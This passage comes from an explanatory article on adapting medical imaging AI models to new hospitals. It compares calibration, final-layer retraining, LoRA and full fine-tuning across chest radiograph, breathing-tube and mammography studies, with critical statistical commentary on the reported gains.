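Fⱼ measures how much weight j mattered for the source data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 100,000, kappa was 0.67 on the trial images but only 0.23 at the hospital, because the model could hardly learn anything new. With λ at 1, the figures were 0.66 and 0.62. Calculating F requires source data, so the developer would have to supply it. A hospital can instead set every Fⱼ to 1, which still keeps the model near its starting point but treats all weights as equally important.

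Gupta and colleagues also traced some of the forgetting to batch normalisation layers, which many networks contain. These layers rescale values inside the network using averages stored during training, and fine-tuning normally replaces those averages with local ones. Keeping the original averages reduced the forgetting, and the model still did well at the new hospital when all layers were trained. A team that freezes layers should check that the stored averages are frozen too.

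Forgetting can do harm even when a hospital uses the model only on its own patients, because the local training cases won't include everything the model will be used on. Images from a scanner the hospital buys next year, or of a tumour it sees twice a year, may be well represented in the source data but absent from the local data. If the model gets worse on these images, testing on local data won't detect it.

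### Which weights to change

The options differ in how many free parameters they have, meaning numbers that training can adjust. Except in the first row, the counts below are for the small version of DINOv2, a general image network that Kutlusan and Li adapted to medical images.

| What training changes | Free parameters | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| A small layer added to the outputs | 2 for one yes/no output | Probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme |
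| The final layer | 385 | How much each existing feature counts towards the result |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | About 74,000 at rank 4, 590,000 at rank 32 | Features at many depths, within limits |
| The last block of layers | About 1.8 million | How the network combines its later features |
| All weights | 22.1 million | In principle, anything |

Features here are the values the network computes just before its final layer, and each responds to some pattern in the image. If the source model already detects the right patterns but weights them wrongly for local patients, retraining the final layer can correct the ranking. If a new scanner changes the image texture so that the features no longer respond to those patterns, earlier layers need retraining too.

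LoRA adjusts the deeper layers by training relatively few parameters. It freezes a layer's grid of weights, W, and adds the product of two thin grids, B × A. If W is 384 by 384, it holds 147,456 weights. At rank 4, B is 384 by 4 and A is 4 by 384, so training adjusts only 3,072 numbers. B normally starts at zero, so the model is identical to the source model before the first step. After training, the team can add B × A into W so that the model runs as fast as before. An even simpler method trains only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its sums, which leaves 51,841 trainable parameters in this network.

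### A breast-density model at two sites

*A Multi-Site Study of a Breast Density Deep Learning Model* (Matthews, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared three of the smallest changes that can be made to a model. Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumours. Radiologists grade density in four categories, from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense). The researchers trained a ResNet-34 network on 672,704 conventional digital mammograms from an academic hospital in the American Midwest, then applied it at two sites to a newer image type, a flat picture computed from a three-dimensional mammogram. Site 1 was the same hospital, so mainly the image type had changed. Site 2 was an outpatient clinic in California, where the patients and radiologists were also different.

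They measured agreement with the reporting radiologists by linearly weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average distance between the two ratings) / (average distance expected by chance)

The distance is the number of categories between the two ratings, and the chance figure is the average distance when the same ratings are paired at random. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the conventional mammograms, the model and the radiologists differed on 17.8% of examinations, nearly always by one category, so the average distance was about 0.18. Random pairing would give about 0.71, so the score is 1 − 0.18/0.71, or 0.75.

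The network produces four raw scores, z, one for each category. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. **Vector calibration** extends Platt scaling to four categories. It multiplies each raw score by one number and adds another, with a separate pair for each category, so it has eight parameters. In a made-up example, scores of 1.0, 1.5, −0.5 and −2.0 for A to D give probabilities of 34%, 56%, 8% and 2%, so the model answers B. If calibration adds 1 to every A score, the probabilities become 59%, 36%, 5% and 1%, and the answer changes to A.

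**Matrix calibration** computes Mz + b, where M is a 4×4 matrix and b holds four constants, for 20 parameters in all. The new score for C can depend on the old scores for B and D as well as C. Matthews and colleagues started both methods from settings that leave the source model unchanged. **Final-layer retraining** replaces the weights that connect the network's 512 features to the four categories. This layer has 512 × 4 weights and 4 constants, or 2,052 parameters. They restarted it from random values and froze all earlier layers.

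With 500 local training images, the results were:

| Method | Free parameters | Kappa, site 1 | Kappa, site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model as is | 0 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Vector calibration | 8 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Matrix calibration | 20 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Final-layer retraining | 2,052 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Matrix calibration clearly improved performance at site 2, where the 95% confidence interval rose from 0.70–0.75 to 0.76–0.81. At site 1, the change from 0.71 to 0.72 could easily be due to chance (P = .80), though 270 test examinations may have been too few to detect a modest gain.

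Fitting eight parameters produced nearly all of the improvement at site 2, which suggests that the model's features already worked there and that its errors came mostly from misjudging how common each category was. The model put 5.7% of site 2's images in category A before matrix calibration and 16.9% after, while the radiologists put 15.3% there. For the simpler decision between dense and non-dense breasts, kappa was 0.84 both before and after. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may also come from learning how the clinic's radiologists distinguish the categories. The clinic's labels were probably more consistent too, since two readers had seen over 80% of the examinations. This may be why the adapted model scored higher there than on images from its original site.

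The team repeated the adaptation with training sets of different sizes, drawing ten random samples at each size. Vector calibration did best with the fewest images, matrix calibration with intermediate numbers, and final-layer retraining with the most. Below about 100 images, some methods made the model worse. A ResNet-34 trained from scratch never outperformed the adapted models, even with all the local training images (11,873 at site 1 and 51,241 at site 2).

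Final-layer retraining used labelled images beyond the 500. Matthews and colleagues chose when to stop retraining using separate validation sets, which held 1,519 images at site 1 and 6,540 at site 2. The two calibration methods stopped by a mathematical rule that needed no further labels.

### What suits 50, 500 and 5,000 cases

**With 50 cases**, the safest choice is to train a small layer on the model's outputs. For a model with one yes/no output, this is just recalibration, so a hospital whose model ranks patients badly probably can't fix the ranking with 50 cases and should collect more labels. *A Few Cases Are All You Need* (2026) fine-tuned a model with LoRA on only ten labelled scans, but that model outlines organs, so each scan had a label for every point in it instead of the single label that a diagnostic case usually has.

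**With 500 cases**, training only the final layer becomes a reasonable choice and may be enough. In *Federated Fine-tuning of SAM-Med3D for MRI-based Dementia Classification* (2025), training only the classification head, which turns the network's features into a diagnosis, gave an AUROC of 0.86, and neither LoRA nor training 92 million weights beat it. LoRA is worth trying if the final layer isn't enough. In *Less Could Be Better* (2024), which used 1% of the labels in the NIH chest radiograph collection (roughly a thousand films), LoRA outperformed training all weights by 2.9 percentage points.

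Retraining the last block or blocks has had mixed results. With 326 labels, it did not improve the ranking of the Guangzhou pneumonia model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of 705 studies by Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), cites opposite results for RETFound, a network pretrained on eye images. Retraining its last four blocks raised AUROC from 0.987 to 0.997 in one study, but retraining the last two cut accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1% in another.

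**With 5,000 cases**, training all weights becomes realistic, but LoRA often does as well. Cortina Uribe and colleagues found the two comparable on radiotherapy scans, with LoRA training 0.5% to 2.5% of the parameters. On much larger public collections of chest radiographs, the gap between the two varied. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reported AUROCs of 0.769 for all weights and 0.767 for LoRA on the NIH films, but 0.848 for all weights and 0.823 for LoRA on films from Stanford. Training all weights may also cause more forgetting. In a brain-tumour study that Phuntsho and colleagues cite, a fully fine-tuned network and a frozen one with a new final layer did about equally well locally, but the frozen one did better on an outside collection.

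Most of these comparisons started from general pretrained networks, not from finished clinical models. The number of cases alone doesn't determine which option is best. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that methods with few free parameters gain the most when data are scarce, but Kutlusan and Li cite a later study that found no such pattern. In Kutlusan and Li's own tests at outside institutions, raising the LoRA rank above 4 didn't improve results on skin images, while results on colonoscopy images were still improving at rank 32, even though the skin training set was larger (2,075 images against 1,305). Phuntsho and colleagues found no option that was consistently best among the 473 studies that made controlled comparisons. A hospital with 500 or more cases should therefore try two or three options, starting with the smallest, and compare them on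 the validation set, by hand or with an automated search. If a larger option is only slightly better there, the smaller one is safer.

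## Gains in chest radiograph models

Few studies have compared a trained chest radiograph model before and after fine-tuning on a new hospital's films, using test films not used to train either version. Most of those studies report a gain, though the Guangzhou pneumonia model is an exception. The size of the gain is harder to estimate because the studies differ in what they measured, how good their labels were and how much the model also learned from other hospitals' films.

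### Fourteen findings at a Canadian institution

A Canadian study, *Machine Learning Model for Chest Radiographs* (2023), comes closest to what an ordinary hospital would do. The researchers trained an ensemble of several neural networks on public collections of chest radiographs to detect 14 findings. They then fine-tuned it on 4,510 examinations from their own institution and tested both versions on 802 local examinations. The reference standard was the radiologists' reports, which can bias the comparison towards the fine-tuned model.

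After fine-tuning, AUROC was above 0.75 for 12 of the 14 findings. Performance improved significantly overall and for six individual findings (P < .01).

A small P value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gain, and a gain can be significant without being large. But 802 examinations are too few to detect a very small gain, so the six significant ones must have exceeded some minimum. When two models score the same patients, the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs is

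√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs, and r is the correlation between them, which is positive because both versions tend to make errors on the same patients. If the two standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, the formula reduces to a single SE, and the difference has to be about 2.58 times that SE to reach P < .01. For AUROCs around 0.80, this gives the following rough minimums.

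| Share of examinations with the finding | Positive examinations out of 802 | Standard error | Smallest gain with P < .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 0.067 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 80 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 240 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the minimums fall to about 0.11, 0.05 and 0.03, so the six significant gains were probably at least a few hundredths each. They may slightly overstate the true gains, because gains inflated by chance are more likely to reach significance. But chance can't explain all six, since 14 tests would produce an average of 0.14 results with P < .01 if fine-tuning had no effect.

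The table also suggests why the other eight findings may have shown no significant gain. If a finding was on 2% of the examinations, the test would usually have missed a real improvement of 0.10. Rare findings are also harder to learn, since 2% of 4,510 is only about 90 positive examples. The source model may already have been close to the best possible score on obvious findings, and radiologists may have described vague ones too inconsistently for any model to match their reports much better. Fine-tuning may also have failed for some of the eight, or made the model slightly worse at detecting them. A hospital that cares about one particular finding therefore can't rely on the overall improvement.

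The study also doesn't show how many examinations a hospital should label, because the researchers fine-tuned with only one amount of local data, 4,510 examinations. Suppose the gain for some finding was 0.05. The model might have gained all of that from the first 500 examinations, in which case the other 4,010 added nothing. It might have improved steadily, in which case another 4,500 would probably help. Or it might have got worse with the first 100 and recovered later. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have had to repeat the fine-tuning with, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examinations, several times at each size, and test every version on the same 802 examinations.

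### Breathing tubes at 23 hospitals

An endotracheal tube carries air from a ventilator into a patient's windpipe. In adults, its tip should usually sit about 3 to 7 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. A tube that goes too deep may ventilate only one lung, so doctors check its position with a chest radiograph.

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of a model that measures the distance from tube tip to carina on chest radiographs. *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), an account by Osaka Metropolitan University, one of the participating institutions, gives the main results. The films came from 2,313 adult intensive-care patients at 23 hospitals in 12 countries, mostly from 2021, and radiologists' measurements were the reference standard. Each hospital contributed about 50 films for training. Before local training,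 the source model's average error was 16.39 mm. Fine-tuning it separately on each hospital's films reduced the error to 12.49 mm, and retraining it at one hospital after another reduced it to 10.58 mm.

The sequential method is called continual learning. The first hospital trains the source model on its own 50 films and passes the new weights to the second hospital, which trains them further on its 50 films, and so on:

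θ₀ → hospital 1 → θ₁ → hospital 2 → θ₂ → … → local site

In continual learning, the model's weights move between hospitals, but the radiographs stay at the hospital that took them. In isolated fine-tuning, each hospital starts again from the initial weights, θ₀. Federated learning, a related method, has all the hospitals train at the same time while a central server combines their updates. *Week 262*, a Doctor Penguin newsletter co-written by Emma Chen, describes continual learning as simpler than federated learning and practical for hospitals with limited IT.

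Continual learning could beat isolated fine-tuning simply because the model trains on more radiographs, about 1,150 after 23 hospitals compared with 50 for each isolated model. Doctor Penguin reports that performance improved as more hospitals took part, which fits this explanation. A model can also easily overfit 50 radiographs, and one already trained on other hospitals' intensive-care radiographs has less left to learn from those 50.

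The other hospitals' films also add variety. Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023) tested the value of variety separately from quantity in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*. They used five large collections from Vietnam, the United States and Spain. They trained each network on either 60,000 films from one collection or 15,000 from each of four, then tested it on a collection it had not trained on.

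With the same total number of films, the mixture usually did slightly better. Its AUROC was higher than the average for networks trained on 60,000 films from one source, by 0.001 to 0.016 for one network design and by 0.007 to 0.036 for another. A well-chosen single source could still do better than the mixture. For the first design, a network trained only on films from an American intensive-care unit had an AUROC of 0.765 on Stanford's films, compared with 0.745 for the mixture.

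Other hospitals' films helped more when a collection had few of its own. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared networks trained on all five collections together with networks trained on each collection alone. For the smallest collection, with 15,000 training films, joint training raised AUROC on its own test films from 0.887 to 0.944. The two largest, with 128,356 and 170,153 training films, gained nothing. These networks were not finished clinical models, and 15,000 films is still 300 times the 50 that each hospital had in the breathing-tube study. But the pattern suggests that a hospital with 50 films has a lot to gain from other hospitals' data, and that the quantity of that data probably matters more than its variety.

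It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in the breathing-tube study came from local adaptation. If the source model was weak on intensive-care films everywhere, another hospital's films might have been nearly as useful as the local ones. The researchers could have checked this by training the model at 22 hospitals and testing it at the 23rd without using that hospital's 50 films, but this was not one of the three approaches they compared. They also did not compare fine-tuning with a constant correction. If the source model measured every distance at some hospital about 8 mm too long, subtracting 8 mm would have fixed much of the error without fine-tuning.

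Continual learning risks catastrophic forgetting at every step. Pooling the films avoids this but requires hospitals to share them. *FactCheXcker* (2024) fine-tuned CarinaNet, a tube-position model, on a private pool of 1,100 intensive-care films from 22 hospitals. Comparing a model trained on a pool like this with one trained on the same films in sequence would show how much performance is lost to forgetting.

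Other continual learning methods try to limit the forgetting. *Task-Agnostic Continual Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification* (2026) presents CARL-XRay, a system that must identify which of its learned tasks a new radiograph belongs to. It chose the correct task 75.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a model trained on all the tasks jointly. Its AUROC was 0.75 when it identified the task itself and 0.74 when the researchers told it the correct task, so its errors in identifying the task had little effect on AUROC.

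The 12.49 mm figure is the relevant one for a hospital acting alone. It represents a 24% reduction in error using about 50 measured films, two-thirds of the improvement that continual learning achieved. However, it is an average over 23 hospitals, and each had only about 50 patients left after setting aside its training films, too few to measure the gain at any one hospital precisely. An average error in millimetres also doesn't show how many misplaced tubes the model would catch. An error of 12 mm is harmless when the tip is 5 cm above the carina, but it could hide a problem when the tip is at 2.5 cm.

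Fifty films may also be more useful for training a model to measure tube position than for training one to diagnose a disease. A distance in millimetres carries more information than a yes or no, and nearly every film in the training set has a tube to measure, while a rare disease might appear on only one film in 50.

### Adapting the adult model to newborns

In 2026, an international group applied the same approach to a much larger change in patient population, adapting a breathing-tube model developed for adults to newborns. The study, with Vishwanatha Rao of the University of Pennsylvania as a co-first author, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported on it in *KI erkennt Lage von Beatmungsschläuchen bei Säuglingen nach zusätzlichem Training genauer* (2026).

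*AI model adapts adult X-rays for neonates* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study of 30 neonatal intensive-care units in 20 countries, with 50 films from each. Without further training, the adult model located anatomical landmarks with an error of 4.30 cm, about the length of a newborn's windpipe. Fine-tuning at each unit alone reduced the error to 1.29 cm, and continual learning reduced it to 0.67 cm. Continual learning gave lower errors at 29 of the 30 units, and the detection of dangerously deep tubes improved at 27.

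In newborns, isolated fine-tuning achieved 83% of the total reduction in error, compared with 67% in adults. One possible reason is that part of the original error was in scale. A model trained only on adults may place the landmarks as far apart as in an adult, and a few dozen films of newborns could be enough to correct that. If so, resizing the images properly might have corrected some of the error without any labels.

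The adapted model had a much larger gain because its starting error made it useless, so almost any sensible training would have helped. The gain doesn't mean that it is better than the adult model. Yesil points out that a misplacement of one centimetre, minor in an adult, can collapse a newborn's lung. An error of 1.29 cm is therefore still too large to rely on, and 0.67 cm leaves little margin. The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether using the model would prevent injuries.

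Adult hospitals got most of the available improvement by fine-tuning on their own radiographs, and the resulting models were perhaps good enough to be useful as a second check. A neonatal unit using only its own radiographs would get a large improvement but still not have a model it could trust, so it has a much stronger reason to look for partners.

### Pneumonia in San Diego

The pneumonia study from the University of California San Diego reports the largest AUROC gain of the chest radiograph studies here, but its local films also had much better labels than the source films. Hurt, Rubel and colleagues (2022), in *Radiologist-Supervised Transfer Learning*, started from a network that marks areas of a chest film likely to show pneumonia. It was trained on 25,684 public films on which annotators had drawn boxes around suspected pneumonia. When the hospital began evaluating it in 2020, radiologists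 noticed that it missed small patches of pneumonia and pneumonia at the bottom of the lungs, especially behind the heart.

The team collected 1,466 consecutive films from patients who had a CT scan on the same day. CT shows the lungs in cross-section, so it reveals pneumonia that the heart or diaphragm hides on an ordinary film. Five chest radiologists used the scans to mark the pneumonia on each film. The team fine-tuned the network on about 80% of these films mixed with some of the original public ones, and tested it on 304 local and 3,684 public films. They also trained a network from scratch on the local films alone.

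| Network | AUROC, San Diego films | AUROC, public films | Overlap with radiologists' markings, San Diego films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model as is | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.147 |
| Trained from scratch on San Diego films | 0.771 | 0.812 | 0.295 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.332 |

The overlap score is the Dice coefficient, with 1 again meaning perfect overlap.

The fine-tuned network was clearly better than both alternatives at ranking San Diego patients. It also did slightly better on the public films. It probably avoided forgetting what it had learned from them because the team kept public films in the training data, which a hospital that receives only a model's weights can't do.

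Sensitivity on the San Diego films rose from 40% to 82%, while specificity fell from 92% to 75%. But Hurt and colleagues chose the source model's threshold on public films and the fine-tuned model's threshold on San Diego films, so these changes combine the effects of fine-tuning and a new threshold. If scores for ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the source model's AUROC of 0.756 would allow about 69% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Resetting its threshold might therefore have produced much of the increase in sensitivity, though with more false alarms. The new threshold suited the San Diego films but not the public ones, where it gave 95% sensitivity but only 52% specificity, even though AUROC had risen.

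The threshold can't explain the AUROC gain of 0.085, but the gain may be somewhat overstated. The team trained 102 candidate networks with different settings and picked the one that did best on the local evaluation films. They describe only an 80/20 split into training and evaluation films, which suggests that they used the same 304 films to choose the network and to test it. An AUROC from 304 films has a standard error of about 0.025, so the best score among 102 similar candidates is probably partly luck. That luck could plausibly add 0.01 or 0.02 to the score, but hardly the full 0.085.

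It is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from the better labels. The San Diego films differed from the public ones in their patients, their equipment and how radiologists had labelled them. A network trained on these films could have improved because it adapted to the local images, or because the CT-based labels identified more accurately where pneumonia was. No network in the study had local films without CT-based labels, or CT-based labels without local films, so the two effects can't be separated.

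Much of the gain in overlap probably came from the style of the labels. The source model was trained on boxes, which usually include some healthy lung around the pneumonia, while the San Diego radiologists marked the affected area itself. A model trained on boxes will match such markings poorly even if it finds the right place. Consistent with this, the network trained from scratch achieved 80% of the improvement in overlap with fewer than 1,200 films.

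The small gain on public films, 0.012, is an unreliable measure of how much the better labels helped, even though adapting to San Diego's equipment shouldn't improve results there. The public films have no CT-based labels, so if the fine-tuned network correctly found a patch of pneumonia that the original annotators had missed, the test counted it as an error. The team had also changed how it calculated the training loss, which could have improved the network by itself.

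Evidence from a different task, nodule detection, suggests that labels can matter a great deal. *Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography* compared networks trained on nodule markings made with reference to CT against networks trained on the NIH collection, whose labels came from reports. On two outside test sets, the networks trained on CT-based labels had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.78, while those trained on NIH labels had 0.71 and 0.73. The first difference, 0.17, is larger than San Diego's 0.085, and the second, 0.05, is smaller. The two training collections also contained different patients and films, so the labels may not explain the whole difference here either.

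A direct test would label the same San Diego films twice, once from the film alone and once with the CT scan. The team could then fine-tune one copy of the source model on each set of labels and test both on CT-labelled films. The difference between the two copies would measure the benefit of better labels, and the first copy's improvement over the source model would measure the benefit of local data with ordinary labels. Until someone does this, a hospital that has only routine reports shouldn't expect a gain of 0.085.

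The choice of patients also limits how widely the result applies. People who have a chest film and a CT scan on the same day are often sicker or harder to diagnose than most, and 48% of these films showed pneumonia. The films date from January to April 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital could still copy the method cheaply, since many hospitals have plenty of patients with same-day scans, but it should also test the result on ordinary films.

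### MedImageInsight

*MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays* (Boya, Magalanadu et al., 2025) also reports a gain from fine-tuning, but it addresses a different question. The researchers fine-tuned MedImageInsight, a general medical image network from Microsoft, to classify chest films as normal or abnormal, using a mixture of NIH films and films from partner hospitals in India and the UK.

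The researchers first froze MedImageInsight's weights and trained five simpler classifiers on its features. The best of these had an AUROC of 0.828 on held-out films. Fine-tuning the network itself raised the AUROC to 0.888. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.168 to 0.137.

The simpler classifiers trained on a sample of 10,000 films, while the fine-tuned network trained on the full set, in which the normal films alone numbered 18,000. Some of the 0.060 difference in AUROC may come from the extra data. A hospital choosing between a frozen network and a fine-tuned one would want a comparison that used the same training films for both.

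The study also has no result from before local fine-tuning, because MedImageInsight was a general pretrained network and not a finished chest film classifier. Boya and colleagues don't say how many films came from the partner hospitals, and they report one score for the whole test set. The network could have raised that score by detecting where a film came from, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models did.

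The company could still use the same data to estimate the local gain. It could train one classifier on the NIH films alone and another on the NIH films plus those of one partner hospital, then test both on new films from that hospital. The difference in performance would be the gain from adding the hospital's own films.

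## Gains in mammography, pathology and CT models

Researchers usually fine-tune a clinical model in only one place, so it is hard to tell whether the gain depended on the model or on the hospital. One exception is a mammography system whose weights New York University (NYU) released in 2019. At least four teams, two in Australia and two in Finland, have since retrained it on their own mammograms, with datasets ranging from fewer than 200 cancers to about 2,000.

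The system has two versions. The image-only version takes the four standard views of a screening examination, two of each breast, and estimates the probability of cancer. The heatmap version also takes two maps of each view. A separate network produces these maps by estimating how likely each small patch of the mammogram is to contain a malignant or a benign lesion. That network was trained on outlines NYU radiologists drew by hand around 855 malignant and 3,158 benign lesions. A cancer may cover only a tiny part of a mammogram, so the maps give the main network information it would otherwise have to extract from millions of pixels.

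### South Australia

Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Transfer Learning Using Local Data*, tested both versions on women from South Australia's public screening programme. They used 3,160 women with lesions confirmed by biopsy or surgery and 3,240 women of similar age without lesions. The team assigned 70% of the women (about 4,480) to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing, according to its description of the data, *BreastScreen South Australia (BSSA) screening mammography dataset*. The 959 test women included 425 with cancer, so the training set must have held about 2,000 cancers.

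| Version | AUROC at NYU | As is in South Australia | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Heatmap | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The image-only version's score fell by 0.07 on Australian data, and fine-tuning recovered 0.06 of that. The heatmap version's score fell by 0.05, and fine-tuning recovered only 0.02, a gain that could be due to chance. Both drops are far smaller than those in the 2026 mammography benchmark.

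When trained from scratch, the image-only version reached an AUROC of 0.66, well below the 0.76 that the source model achieved with no local training. The labels did not mark where in the image a cancer was, and 4,480 women were too few for a network starting from random weights to learn this. Training on the same women's data did improve a network whose weights already responded to cancers.

For the heatmap version, training from scratch did as well as fine-tuning, but only the main network started from random weights. The network that produces the heatmaps kept its NYU weights because the team had no local lesion outlines to retrain it on. The "from scratch" model therefore still relied on about 4,000 lesions outlined in New York. Starting the main network from NYU weights made a large difference only in the version without heatmaps, and very little when the heatmaps already supplied the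 same information.

The heatmap version scored 0.84 without fine-tuning, higher than the image-only version's 0.82 after fine-tuning. A hospital using the image-only version would have gained more by switching to the heatmap version than by labelling mammograms from 4,480 women for fine-tuning.

Even the fine-tuned heatmap version was not good enough to read mammograms on its own. *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*, a summary of the model by Condon and colleagues, attributes this to low specificity. With the threshold set to catch more than 90% of cancers, specificity was about 60%, so the model would flag about four in ten women without cancer.

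### Finland

Africano, Arponen and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer learning for the generalization of artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection*, retrained what they call a state-of-the-art American system on mammograms from 191 Finnish women with breast cancer and 191 matched healthy women. The system is almost certainly NYU's, because it has the same two versions, with American AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.88, and Africano names NYU as the developer in a master's thesis from the same project, *Transfer Learning in Data-limited Scenarios for Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2022).

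The image-only version's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.61, and the heatmap version's fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Neither change was significant. The formula for comparing two AUROCs on the same patients gives a rough 95% range for each change, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the scores before and after.

| Version and country | Change in AUROC | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only, South Australia | +0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
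| Image-only, Finland | +0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Heatmap, South Australia | +0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Heatmap, Finland | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 |

The image-only version improved by almost the same amount in both countries. The Finnish gain fell short of significance mainly because 382 women are too few to measure a change of 0.05 precisely. The heatmap version's two results are also compatible, since a true gain of 0.01 would fit both. But the Finnish result would fit a loss of 0.08 as well, and a hospital with a result like that should keep the source model.

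The system's performance before retraining differed much more between the countries. The image-only version scored 0.20 lower in Finland than in South Australia, and the heatmap version scored 0.12 lower. Retraining did not close either gap. A small training set can explain why fine-tuning achieved little, but it cannot explain the source model's poor performance before fine-tuning.

The Finnish patients and scanners are unlikely to be the main cause. Isosalo, Inkinen and colleagues (2023), in *Independent evaluation of a multi-view multi-task convolutional neural network breast cancer classification*, fine-tuned the heatmap version on 8,829 examinations from the Finnish city of Oulu, 362 of them with cancer. All the images came from GE machines, which were not represented in the NYU training data. On 2,208 other examinations, the fine-tuned model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85, depending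 on the view, and the source model was nearly as good. Among examinations that the screening radiologists had found suspicious, fine-tuning improved cancer detection only slightly.

How the studies selected women may explain part of the gap. Africano's thesis matched each woman with cancer to a healthy woman of the same age, imaged on the same type of machine in the same year, so that a model could not score well by recognising age or equipment. The Oulu team did not match women this way, so its test may have been easier. But the South Australian controls were also matched for age, and the model did much better there.

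Image preparation is another possible explanation. In South Australia, the source model did worse on full-size images than on images shrunk to the size NYU had used. Matching the images' brightness to a few NYU samples was meant to help but made performance considerably worse. In his thesis, Africano resampled all the Finnish mammograms to one standard resolution. If the detection study did the same, and the resampled images differed from the format the NYU model was designed for, the model would have scored lower before fine-tuning, and data from a few hundred women might not have been enough to correct the problem.

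Training settings could also have limited the gain. Africano's thesis used the NYU system for a harder task, predicting cancer from mammograms taken two years before diagnosis, with 143 women in each group. He froze the layers that compute the image features and retrained only the final ones. AUROC fell from 0.57 to 0.55, which he attributed to the small dataset. But the retrained model scored only 0.58 on its own training cases, so it had learned almost nothing from them, let alone overfitted them. The task may have been too hard, or retraining only the final layers may have changed too little of the network. If the detection study used the same settings, adding more women might not have helped much. Isosalo and colleagues got their best results by training the whole network.

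Their experiment also limits what a hospital can conclude from the South Australian model trained from scratch. Their heatmap version performed poorly when trained from random weights, even with the same NYU heatmaps. They had 362 cancers for training, compared with about 2,000 for Condon and colleagues. The heatmaps seem to make up for missing source weights only when there are many local cancers in the training data.

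Fine-tuning in Oulu also made the system's separate estimate for benign findings somewhat less accurate among the suspicious examinations. Finnish radiologists use "benign" for a wider range of findings than American ones do, which may have made the category hard to learn. There was no sign that the Finnish training worsened cancer detection elsewhere, as performance on 86 Portuguese examinations was about the same before and after it.

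The evidence therefore doesn't show that 191 cancers are too few and 2,000 are enough. The South Australian team could test this directly by fine-tuning the system again on 115 cancers chosen at random from the team's own data. That is about the number Africano and colleagues would have trained on if they split their data as in the thesis.

### Four public models on Australian mammograms

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context*, tested four public models on 856 Australian women with biopsy-proven cancer and 856 without. Although the title uses the word "recalibrating", they fine-tuned the models by changing their weights. They divided the women into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Three groups contained 642 cancers, but each model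 trained on slightly fewer because the researchers set some aside to decide when to stop training.

One of the four models, I&H, is the NYU system, apparently in its heatmap version. GMIC and GLAM are later models trained on the same NYU data. The fourth, End2End, was trained on scanned film mammograms. *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography* describes fine-tuning models of this kind on as few as 20 patients.

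| Model | As is, all cancers | Fine-tuned, all cancers | As is, high-agreement cancers | Fine-tuned, high-agreement cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMIC | 0.824 | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.910 |
| GLAM | 0.817 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.906 |
| I&H | 0.806 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.891 |
| End2End | 0.784 | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.874 |

All four models improved significantly, by 0.040 to 0.060 on the full set. The NYU system gained 0.046, rising from 0.806 to 0.852. In South Australia, it rose from 0.84 to 0.86, less than half as much, with about three times as many cancers. This fits the idea that the starting score affects the gain as much as the number of local cases does.

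Two radiologists had drawn boxes around each cancer, and their boxes matched almost perfectly on the 238 high-agreement cancers. The source models, which had no local training, scored 0.035 to 0.041 higher on these cancers, and the fine-tuned models also scored higher. Fine-tuning added 0.045 to 0.055 in this group, much the same as in the full set. Radiologists are more likely to draw the same box around a cancer with clear edges, and such cancers are probably easier for any model to detect. Jiang and colleagues instead conclude from the higher scores that high-quality data are important for training. The table doesn't support this well, because the source models scored higher without local training and the labels weren't more accurate in this group, since biopsies had confirmed every cancer in the study.

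The team also tried sharpening local contrast in the images, which requires no labels. Without fine-tuning, this raised GMIC's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.836, about a fifth of the gain from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it added only 0.006. These gains may be slightly overstated because the team chose the contrast settings using GMIC's AUROC on the same collection.

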